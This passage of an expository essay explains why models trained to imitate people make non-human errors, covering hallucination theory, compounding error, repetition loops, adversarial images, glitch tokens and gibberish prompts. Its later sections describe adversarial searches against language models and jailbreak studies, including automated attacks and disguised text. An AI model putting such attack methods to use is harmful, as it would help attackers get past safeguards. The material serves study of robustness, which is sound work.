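apart from correction terms that are small when the data set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Unlike the clerk's guessed payment day, these inventions do add to the excess loss. If the training text never contains a false birthday, an imitator that invents 20% of them has an excess loss of at least 0.22 nats per birthday.

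The 2025 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues extends the theorem to models that answer questions and to training text in which people admit ignorance. The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The test set is half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this test set. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the classifier can do little better than chance, so the model's error rate is high.

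These inventions are often errors that a person would not make. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the authors, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that three chatbots each made up a different answer when asked what PGGB stands for. A reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context. But people do bluff in exams, as the researchers point out, so whether an invention is non-human depends on the setting.

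The theorem gives no reason to expect mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that published papers are usually mentioned many times, so when a model invents references, the cause may be limited capacity. A model can avoid inventing facts by saying "I don't know" more often than calibration would allow. Reward-based training can teach this, but Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, which encourages developers to keep models that guess.

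Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved in the same framework that any model which produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for anything a model can infer.

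Unlimited error-free data would solve the problem in principle, because a perfect copy of true text contains no falsehoods. But a larger collection adds new facts that appear only once, as well as second mentions of old ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. A larger model cannot recover a fact that its data never contained, but it can look the fact up if it has access to a source that contains it.

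### Blending two sensible choices

An imitator can also combine two things that people do into one that nobody does. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The imitator can only represent its steering as a bell curve of fixed width around one angle. After training on the driver's choices, it drives straight into the obstacle.

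Call the driver's two steering angles −1 and +1, and suppose they are equally common. For a bell curve of fixed width, the log loss is lowest where the average squared distance between its center μ and the driver's angles is smallest:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu+1)^2=\mu^2+1$$

The average is lowest at μ = 0, straight ahead, where it is 1. Always steering right would be safe, but the average would be 2, so training leads the imitator to steer straight ahead and crash.

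More demonstrations would only center the curve more exactly on the obstacle. A more flexible model, such as one with two bell curves or a separate probability for each steering angle, would solve the problem. Language models already give each token its own probability, so they don't have to average two words into a third. If the driver chose a side based on something the imitator could observe, such as the position of another car, giving the imitator that information would also help.

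Ke and colleagues kept the simple model but changed the loss. They used the imitator's own behavior and the demonstrations to estimate the reverse divergence, and trained the imitator to reduce it. In their experiments, this led the imitator to settle on one of the demonstrator's options, while training with the usual divergence led it to choose something between them.

### Probability spread over unlikely outputs

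Even a flexible, well-informed imitator usually gives a little probability to each of many things that no person would do. Kalai and Vempala observe that language models commonly give every possible string some probability, so they will occasionally produce a false one, and that what matters is the total probability of the false strings. Suppose that 99,000 tokens would be out of place at some point in a text and that the model gives each of them a probability of 1 in 10 million. Their total probability is about 1%.

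Training does little to remove this residue, because log loss penalizes a model much more for leaving out things people do than for including things they don't. A learner with limited records also has no good reason to rule out everything it has not seen. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its probability on the next trial as 1/(*n* + 2). After 50,000 e-mails in which the clerk never sent the company's savings to a stranger, the rule gives about a 1 in 50,000 chance that the clerk will do so in the next one, the same risk as in the earlier example of the emptied account.

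The rule uses only the count, and ten times as much mail reduces its estimate to a tenth. If the company then uses the imitator to answer ten times as many e-mails, the yearly risk returns to its original level. A model that has also learned from other text how clerks treat their employers' money could justify a far lower probability, so more capacity and broader data both help. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have little to learn from, and it may also assign some probability to a simple behavior that no person would choose.

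## What happens when an imitator acts on the results of its own actions?

An imitator's mistakes can take it into situations for which it has no examples. Suppose the clerk's imitator promises a refund that the clerk would never have offered, and the customer writes back to ask when the money will arrive. The clerk's mail has no examples of what to write after such a promise, so the imitator has little to base its next reply on and is more likely to make another mistake. A robot arm that drifts off the demonstrator's path has the same problem if the recordings don't show how to return to it. Researchers call this compounding error. A test on recorded mail cannot reveal it, because every test message comes from a conversation that the clerk conducted.

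### How fast errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper limit on this damage that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task, *T*. Let ε be the probability that the imitator picks a wrong action in the situations that the demonstrator visits. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the imitator's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *T*²ε.

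Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The imitator makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). At worst it never finds its way back and gets all the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

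If each mistake affects only its own step, the expected number of mistakes is *T*ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is 0.1, while the upper bound is 10. An imitator that never recovers from a mistake makes 4.9 on average.

| Steps | Recovers at once (*T*ε) | Never recovers | Upper bound (*T*²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

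These averages combine very different runs. In the 100-step task, about 90% of the runs by the imitator that never recovers contain no mistakes. In the other 10%, it gets about half the steps wrong.

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound of *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the demonstrator can always repair the damage within a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But in this bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, so the demonstrator's ability to recover does not help if the imitator has never seen how to do it.

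The DAgger algorithm supplies the missing examples by having the demonstrator label the situations that the imitator has reached. The imitator then trains again on the old and new examples together. This remedy also works against self-delusion. If an imitator can tell that it is starting to drift, it could also ask for help.

Even constant access to the demonstrator does not help in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite list of situations, where knowing the right action in one does not help predict the right action in another. They proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, no method can avoid error that grows quadratically with the length of the task on every such task. Imitators used in practice do generalize between situations, and later theory accounts for this.

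### When one of the models matches the demonstrator

The *T*²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead use their length-independent ceiling on the squared Hellinger distance to limit the damage that remains after training on *n* complete demonstrations. Besides realizability, they assume that the total reward available in a run is at most *R*, however long the run is. The imitator must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that the number of candidate models *M* does not multiply with length. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's expected shortfall is, with confidence 1 − η, at most

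$$\frac{8R\ln(2M/\eta)}{n}$$

The proof works with whole runs. An imitator and a demonstrator who start in the same place pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. In a run with a disagreement, the imitator loses at most *R*, however far it strays from the demonstrator's path. The ceiling on the Hellinger distance means that the chance of such a run falls in proportion to 1/*n*.

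If every step carries its own reward, *R* equals *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². The guarantee is weaker for demonstrators who vary their behavior, as people do. The shortfall then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed still grows with *T*².

Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The imitators did not fall further behind their demonstrators as the tasks got longer. The demonstrators were neural networks, which are easier for another network to match than a person is.

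### When none of the models matches

Without realizability, the guarantee fails, and Rohatgi and colleagues found that the squared Hellinger distance can grow in proportion to length. Suppose training can produce only two models, both flawed. The first writes as people do, except in one kind of text that makes up 0.1% of its output and of theirs. On that kind it incurs an extra 1 nat of loss per token. The second model writes gibberish in 30% of its texts and is otherwise perfect. The first model's excess loss is 0.1 nats for texts of 100 tokens and 0.5 nats for texts of 500. The second model's is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, at any length. Training therefore selects the first model if the texts are 100 tokens long, but the model that writes gibberish if they are 500.

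Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the loss for each token cannot solve this in general, because any method that adds up losses step by step can suffer the same growth in error. Their proof, however, uses a case in which the best candidate is already extremely close to the demonstrator. Comparing candidates on whole sequences avoids the growth but takes an impractical amount of computation.

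A later paper, *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026), seems to contradict this. It proves that length does not amplify misspecification error, provided no candidate makes a human token vastly less probable than people do. The two results define a good copy differently. The later paper measures error by the KL divergence over whole texts, and by that measure the model that writes gibberish is the better one at 500 tokens, so training selects the right model. For non-human errors, the Hellinger distance is the better guide in this example. The first model's KL divergence of 0.5 nats would allow up to 39% non-human texts, but it writes them at most 0.1% of the time.

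Experiments also point to misspecification. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), imitators lacked some of the demonstrator's information, and their errors compounded strongly with task length. DAgger reduced the effect. The paper suggests that misspecification is a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of data, because Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where imitators weren't missing this information.

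### When actions are continuous

Both the *T*²ε bound and Foster and colleagues' result depend on the imitator matching the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time. An imitator can do this when it chooses words or chess moves, but a robot that should turn a joint by 20 degrees will almost never turn it by exactly that much. Turning it by 20.1 degrees counts as an error. The robot's error rate is therefore close to 1 at every step, however small the errors are, and neither bound guarantees anything.

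Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when an imitator acts on the results of its own actions, its errors can grow exponentially, even under assumptions that seem favorable. The demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably, and the physical system is stable, so the effects of a small push die away quickly. The imitator learns only from recordings and does not know the system's dynamics. Its action depends smoothly on the current situation alone, apart from random noise of a fixed kind. In some tasks, its error in use exceeds the achievable training error by a factor that grows like 1.05^*T* over *T* steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. 1.05^*T* is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

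The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilize the other. The recordings are not enough to determine which system the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would be a poor imitation. In a simulation of such a task, a simple imitator's errors kept growing. Taking random actions or no action did worse at first, but the errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every trained imitator.

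The exponential growth can be avoided in stable systems. More complex imitators can avoid it in this particular construction, and even simple cloning works when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponential growth.

Robot developers already use one of the remedies, action chunking, in which the imitator carries out several predicted actions before making another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that chunking keeps the robot's motion stable. The paper also recommends adding noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026)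 argues instead that chunking helps mainly because a chunk relies on an earlier observation, made when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations.

### A test on a real robot arm

Developers often choose between robot imitators by validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations held out of training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares this loss with the results of 930 attempts on a low-cost robot arm. In each attempt, the arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball placed alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of imitator (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and scored 82 trained versions on 25 other demonstrations. Because the four kinds use different losses, Cowling also measured action error, the average difference between the imitator's actions and the demonstrator's.

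For each kind of imitator, versions with lower action error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlations between error and success ranged from −0.23 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that success always rose as error fell. But the number of training demonstrations alone predicted success just as well. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not predict which would do better.

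Across different kinds of imitator, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error when trained on the full recordings, yet it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, because Cowling compared 24 actions at a time for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and later actions are harder to predict.

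The main problem was that the arm often never moved, which ended 96% of the attempts by Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings and 47% of SmolVLA's. The recordings begin with a pause before the demonstrator moves, during which the correct prediction is to stay still. If the arm stays still, the scene doesn't change, so the model makes the same prediction again. Some imitation-trained driving systems fail to restart after a stop for a similar reason. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

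The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. When SmolVLA's arm moved, its action error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only two models that Cowling scored over the same number of actions. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, and in attempts where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Over all attempts, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

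For two of the imitators, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was even less useful than action error. During training, their validation loss rose two- to fivefold, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Their loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration, rather than how well it chooses actions.

The study covers one task on one arm, and most versions had only ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The room was also darker than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings moved the arm in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light, so the pauses were not the only reason the arm stayed still. None of the four imitators trains on the log loss of its actions, so the results do not directly test Foster and colleagues' theory.

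### Language models that continue from their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more errors when their context already contains their own errors. In a long task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, Gemma3 12B did better when it could see only its most recent turns. That remedy works only if the model doesn't need the earlier turns. Asking models to check their work did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on model size, but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

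A model can also get stuck repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2019. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) recounts their finding that text becomes generic and repetitive when the system searches for the most probable continuation or samples at a low temperature. Lower temperatures make the system favor probable tokens more strongly, and at zero it always takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. The ceilings on non-human output assume that the model samples from its own probabilities, so they do not apply here.

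Researchers have proposed several explanations besides the decoding rule. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) surveys ones based on duplicated training text, the log-loss objective, or parts of the network that copy earlier passages. In one experiment on training data, Li and colleagues varied how much repetition the text contained and found that the models' output changed with it.

Training data may not fully explain repetition. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started models with two random tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, letting the model see only the last two. The small model Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo-125m from 5%, although both were trained on the same collection of text. The comparison does not identify the cause and is only weak evidence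 about ordinary writing. When models could see 16 tokens, the effect disappeared in four of six.

### Why current models still loop

Looping became less severe as models and training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues tested open models on competition mathematics problems and counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. A perfect imitator would loop no more often than the larger model, so most of the smaller model's loops are imitation errors.

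The researchers attribute some of these errors to some actions being harder to learn than others. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell which of five possible steps is right, log-loss training teaches it to give each one a probability of 14%. The probability of restating the fact stays at 30%, which is now the highest, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. This fits the finding that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

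A higher temperature makes the student try other steps and largely removes the loops. The student still does not learn which step is right, and its answers remained much longer than the teacher's.

Once a loop has begun, each repetition tends to make the next one more probable, and the decoding rule can then make escape impossible. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the chance of staying in a loop is the product of the chances of continuing it at each step. If each repetition has a 99% chance of leading to another, a loop has about a 37% chance of lasting for 100 more. But under nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in the same work that described the repetition problem, a 90% cutoff forces the system to choose any token with a probability of at least 90%. If every token in the loop reaches that level and stays there, the loop cannot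 end.

Chen and Wang tested this on 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters by feeding them passages repeated up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of the passages were inescapable through the last ten repetitions under nucleus sampling, but none were under plain sampling. In ordinary use, loops were most common in structured output such as lists and data records. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers to prompts for structured output and none of its answers to prompts for prose.

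One common remedy for loops, called DRY, penalizes a token more heavily the longer the passage it would repeat. To protect formatting, it restarts its measurement at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so loops made of short lines can avoid a heavy penalty. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this cut loops from 167 to 34, and none of those 34 ran to the length limit. DRY's penalty also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since sound reasoning often requires repetition. When the new penalty replaced it, accuracy returned to the default level and only one of the 1,800 outputs ran to the limit.

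## Can a chosen input push an imitator outside the human range?

The errors described so far arise without anyone looking for them, but an attacker can also search for an input that makes the imitator fail. Suppose a fraudster has a copy of the clerk's imitator and tries e-mails on it until one gets it to send the company's savings. That e-mail is a payment request followed by a line of senseless characters. The real clerk would have ignored the characters or asked the sender to write again. Researchers call an input found this way an adversarial input.

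### Why a low average loss gives little protection

The imitation loss counts each situation in proportion to how often it occurs, and a search can pick situations that almost never occur. Let *w* be the share of the clerk's ordinary mail that would make the imitator fail. Suppose that on this mail the imitator behaves like the clerk only with probability *s*, and that it copies the clerk perfectly on the rest. Its excess loss is

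$$w\ln\frac{1}{s}$$

If *w* is one in a trillion and *s* is 1%, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹² nats per e-mail. Ordinary customers would almost certainly never set off the failure, but a fraudster who has found one of these e-mails can set it off 99% of the time.

Many inputs could push an imitator outside the human range, because its training data contain almost none of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. The model still assigns a probability to every possible reply to each of the remaining strings, but the training data constrain those probabilities only indirectly.

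Finding a bad input is easier than these numbers suggest, because a neural network's output mostly changes smoothly with its internal values. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute which small changes to an input would make a chosen output more probable. In an image, many small changes add up. Image classifiers commonly take 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. If all of them affected a label's score equally strongly, shifting each one slightly to raise the score would change the score about 390 times as much as random shifts of the same size typically would. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with this kind of explanation, and Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that imperceptible changes can alter a network's label.

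One remedy, adversarial training, makes the search part of the training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its label, *f*<sub>θ</sub> the network with parameters θ, and *S* the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum. In practice *S* contains only small changes to the training images, so this method gives the network no direct guidance about images that are further away.

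### The same altered image, shown to networks and people

An image classifier trained on people's labels is also an imitator, with the image as the situation and the label as the action. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an adversarial image is defined by causing a mistake, whether or not people would make the same one. Finding out whether the mistake is non-human requires showing the image to people.

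Elsayed and colleagues did so with 38 participants. They altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog, changing each color value by up to 32 levels on a scale of 256. The alterations also fooled two networks that were not used to design them, between 57% and 89% of the time. The participants saw each image for about 70 milliseconds and then chose between two labels. They made more mistakes than in a control condition, in which the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and puts the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. People with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

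Veerabadran and colleagues then dropped the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two differently altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In some trials the photograph showed something else, such as an omelet. On average, people picked the version that the networks favored about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. When the alteration changed each color value by at most two levels, people in one of the experiments chose the expected version 52% of the time, while a network not used in the search chose it 85.3% of the time.

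People and networks share some sensitivity to these alterations. But the alterations influence people mainly when the photograph gives them no reason to prefer either answer. When the researchers asked participants to label a single image, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. A network that calls such an omelet a cat is outside the human range, even if people who have to choose would lean slightly toward "cat".

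Psychologists have disagreed about how much further the similarity goes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to a wide range of fooling images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options. They attribute much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Even the more favorable result does not put the networks' labels inside the human range, because a person can guess that a machine would call a patch of static a robin without seeing a robin in it.

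### Altered images that no longer show the labeled object

Robustness tests usually count an error whenever the network's answer differs from the label of the original photograph. This is unfair if the alteration has changed what the image shows. If a photograph of a horse has been altered so that everyone sees a bird, the test is invalid, because a network that answers "bird" is giving the same answer as people.

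Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained the most robust classifier of its time for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and attacked it with changes of up to 8 levels per color value. It still labeled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the classifier. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier. The others showed no clear object of the labeled kind.

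Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%, so those images account for a little over a quarter of its errors. On the 1,902 valid images that fooled the network, the three people gave the original label about 83% of the time on average. Most of these errors look non-human, though three raters from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample. The researchers also could not search for the alterations that would fool those three people most.

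### Images that only a network recognizes

A small alteration tests whether the network changes its answer when people would not. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, checking whether the network keeps its answer when people can no longer recognize anything. They used metamers, which in perception research are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart.

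Researchers fed a photograph to a network and recorded the activity at one of its processing stages. They then gradually adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Everything the network computes afterwards depends on that activity, so it gives the adjusted image the same label as the photograph. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories.

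Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. People's accuracy on metamers from the last stages of ten standard vision networks fell to near chance (about 6% with 16 categories), while the networks recognized them as well as natural images. The same thing happened with two networks that recognize spoken words. People picked each word from a list of 793, and their accuracy dropped sharply for late-stage metamers, many of which sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without human labels were no easier for people to recognize.

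Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable, but never as recognizable as natural images. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Most late-stage metamers were also unrecognizable to other networks, so each network has its own blind spots. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) built metamers for several networks at once, which can cancel out these individual blind spots. With convolutional networks, this could produce natural-looking, recognizable images. With robust transformers, the type of network behind language models, the images could look natural but still scored low for recognizability.

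Borji got a similar result by altering CIFAR-10 photographs as heavily as possible while keeping the network's label fixed. The network stayed fully confident even as the photographs turned into colored noise. A second network, used in place of a human viewer, recognized only 48.5% of them, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap between the first network and people. Random noise of the same strength made the photographs even harder for the second network to recognize, so Borji's alterations had preserved some real features of the objects.

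These images are a harsh test because a classifier has to pick one of its categories even when a person could say the image is noise, and its training included no images without a recognizable subject. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching for images that people recognize. They compared four adversarially trained classifiers in pairs, using an image generator to find pictures that one network would label, for example, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

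The ten people mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other nine matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and did no better on pictures that all ten people had labeled the same way.

The average had to be near 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and a person's choice had to match one of them. The even spread of matches across the four networks is more informative. If one network had drawn its category boundaries where people do, it would have matched their choices about 86% of the time, and the other three would have matched them less often.

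Seventeen other robust classifiers give more direct evidence, because the researchers had not used them to find the pictures. On average, they agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, more often than the four attacked networks did but less often than two people agreed with each other (81.3%). The gap between classifiers and people is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were ones on which some robust classifiers disagree.

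### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

People can accidentally run into inputs that language models handle badly. Developers normally fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, and some of those tokens hardly ever occur in the training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that the model has too few examples to learn a stable internal representation of them. Rumbelow and Watkins first documented such "glitch tokens" in 2023, when they found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat certain tokens correctly. Land and Bartolo automated the search for them in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

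These tokens barely affect the average loss. If one of them appears once in 10 billion tokens of text and adds 10 nats of excess loss each time, it raises the average excess loss by a billionth of a nat per token.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that glitch tokens persist in current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their main example, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons. Without the space, the name becomes a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. Someone who had never heard of the library might also guess that it was a game, but a person who knew it would hardly forget it because of a missing space.

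Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. On average, a model failed at least one of three tasks on 14.88% of its tokens: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This figure overstates the problem, because models often struggle to spell or count letters in words they otherwise handle well, as with the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The researchers also split each failing token into smaller, well-trained ones, without changing the text or the model. This fixed 85.10% of the failing tokens on average. The text is identical to a human reader before and after the split, so these failures depended on a feature of the input that people never encounter.

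### Strings without meaning

A search can also produce text that a model reacts to as no reader would. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) replaced words in natural sentences so that a model rated the result at least as probable as the original. They then asked 100 English speakers which sentence they would be more likely to come across. People systematically preferred the originals, and the ratings of all nine models predicted their choices worse than a coin toss. In another test, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people who saw the pair chose the second. The models are long outdated, but log loss still penalizes a model only weakly for giving probability to such sentences.

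Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for gibberish that would make a model write a sentence of their choice, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article about a footballer. They often succeeded with the open models of the time. No person would answer the gibberish with that sentence. Fewer than 20% of the strings still worked after losing a single token. Such isolated failures are very hard to hit by chance, so tests on ordinary text miss them.

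Text that looks like gibberish to people can still carry meaning for a model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, scrambled short passages and inserted symbols and stray words, searching for versions that two models could translate back. Five other models then answered questions about the passages from these versions. They were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for words that were merely shuffled and mixed with symbols. The correct answers are not errors, although it is strange that a model can produce them. Some key words, such as "stock" and "20%", survive in the published examples, so a patient person might also work out part of the meaning.

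### People can be manipulated too

Some clerks send money to fraudsters who pose as managers by e-mail. If the clerk's imitator falls for the same e-mails about as often as clerks do, it has made a human error. The line of senseless characters contains no claim a clerk could believe and no threat a clerk could fear, so its effect on the imitator has no human counterpart. The company could tell the two cases apart by sending the same messages to real clerks.

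Published counts of attacks on language models rarely separate non-human errors from errors a person might make. They mostly concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an assistant to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Some people would comply with such requests too, so a successful jailbreak is not in itself a non-human error. Jailbreaks may also use the tactics of human manipulators, such as telling a story or claiming authority.

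Attackers can still find inputs that work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, and attacks that disguised the text by a fixed method almost never worked. Most successes came from automated attacks that kept adjusting their wording based on the model's responses. These models stood out for their resistance to misleading framing, not to this kind of automated search. Newer versions were not always more robust.

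Smaller models seem to be weaker against disguised text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Disguised text was the most successful of five kinds of attack, and a model's size did not predict how well it resisted. This weakness looks less human than being fooled by a story, because a person who deciphers a disguised request knows it is the same request and has no new reason to grant it.

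A deeper version of the objection is that people might also have senseless triggers, undiscovered because nobody can run such a search on a brain. Feather and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to a network's training or design removed many of its private blind spots, so a system that recognizes things need not have so many. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that people have them to the same degree.

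The difference in access matters to the company even if people do have such triggers. A fraudster with a copy of the imitator can test millions of messages in private and send only the one that works. That message may also work on every other company that uses the same model. The fraudster cannot copy the clerk, who would probably become suspicious after a few strange e-mails.

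## How closely do models' ordinary mistakes match people's?

Most of an imitator's mistakes happen when no fraudster is involved. Suppose the clerk and the imitator answer the same 100 e-mails and each gets 80 right. The company can't tell from these scores whether the imitator makes the clerk's mistakes, because the two could have gone wrong on the same 20 e-mails or on entirely different ones.

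### Error consistency

Some overlap is due to chance. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would be right on 64 e-mails (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4, so their results would agree on 68. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far the agreement between two solvers exceeds this level. They call it error consistency, and it is an application of a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

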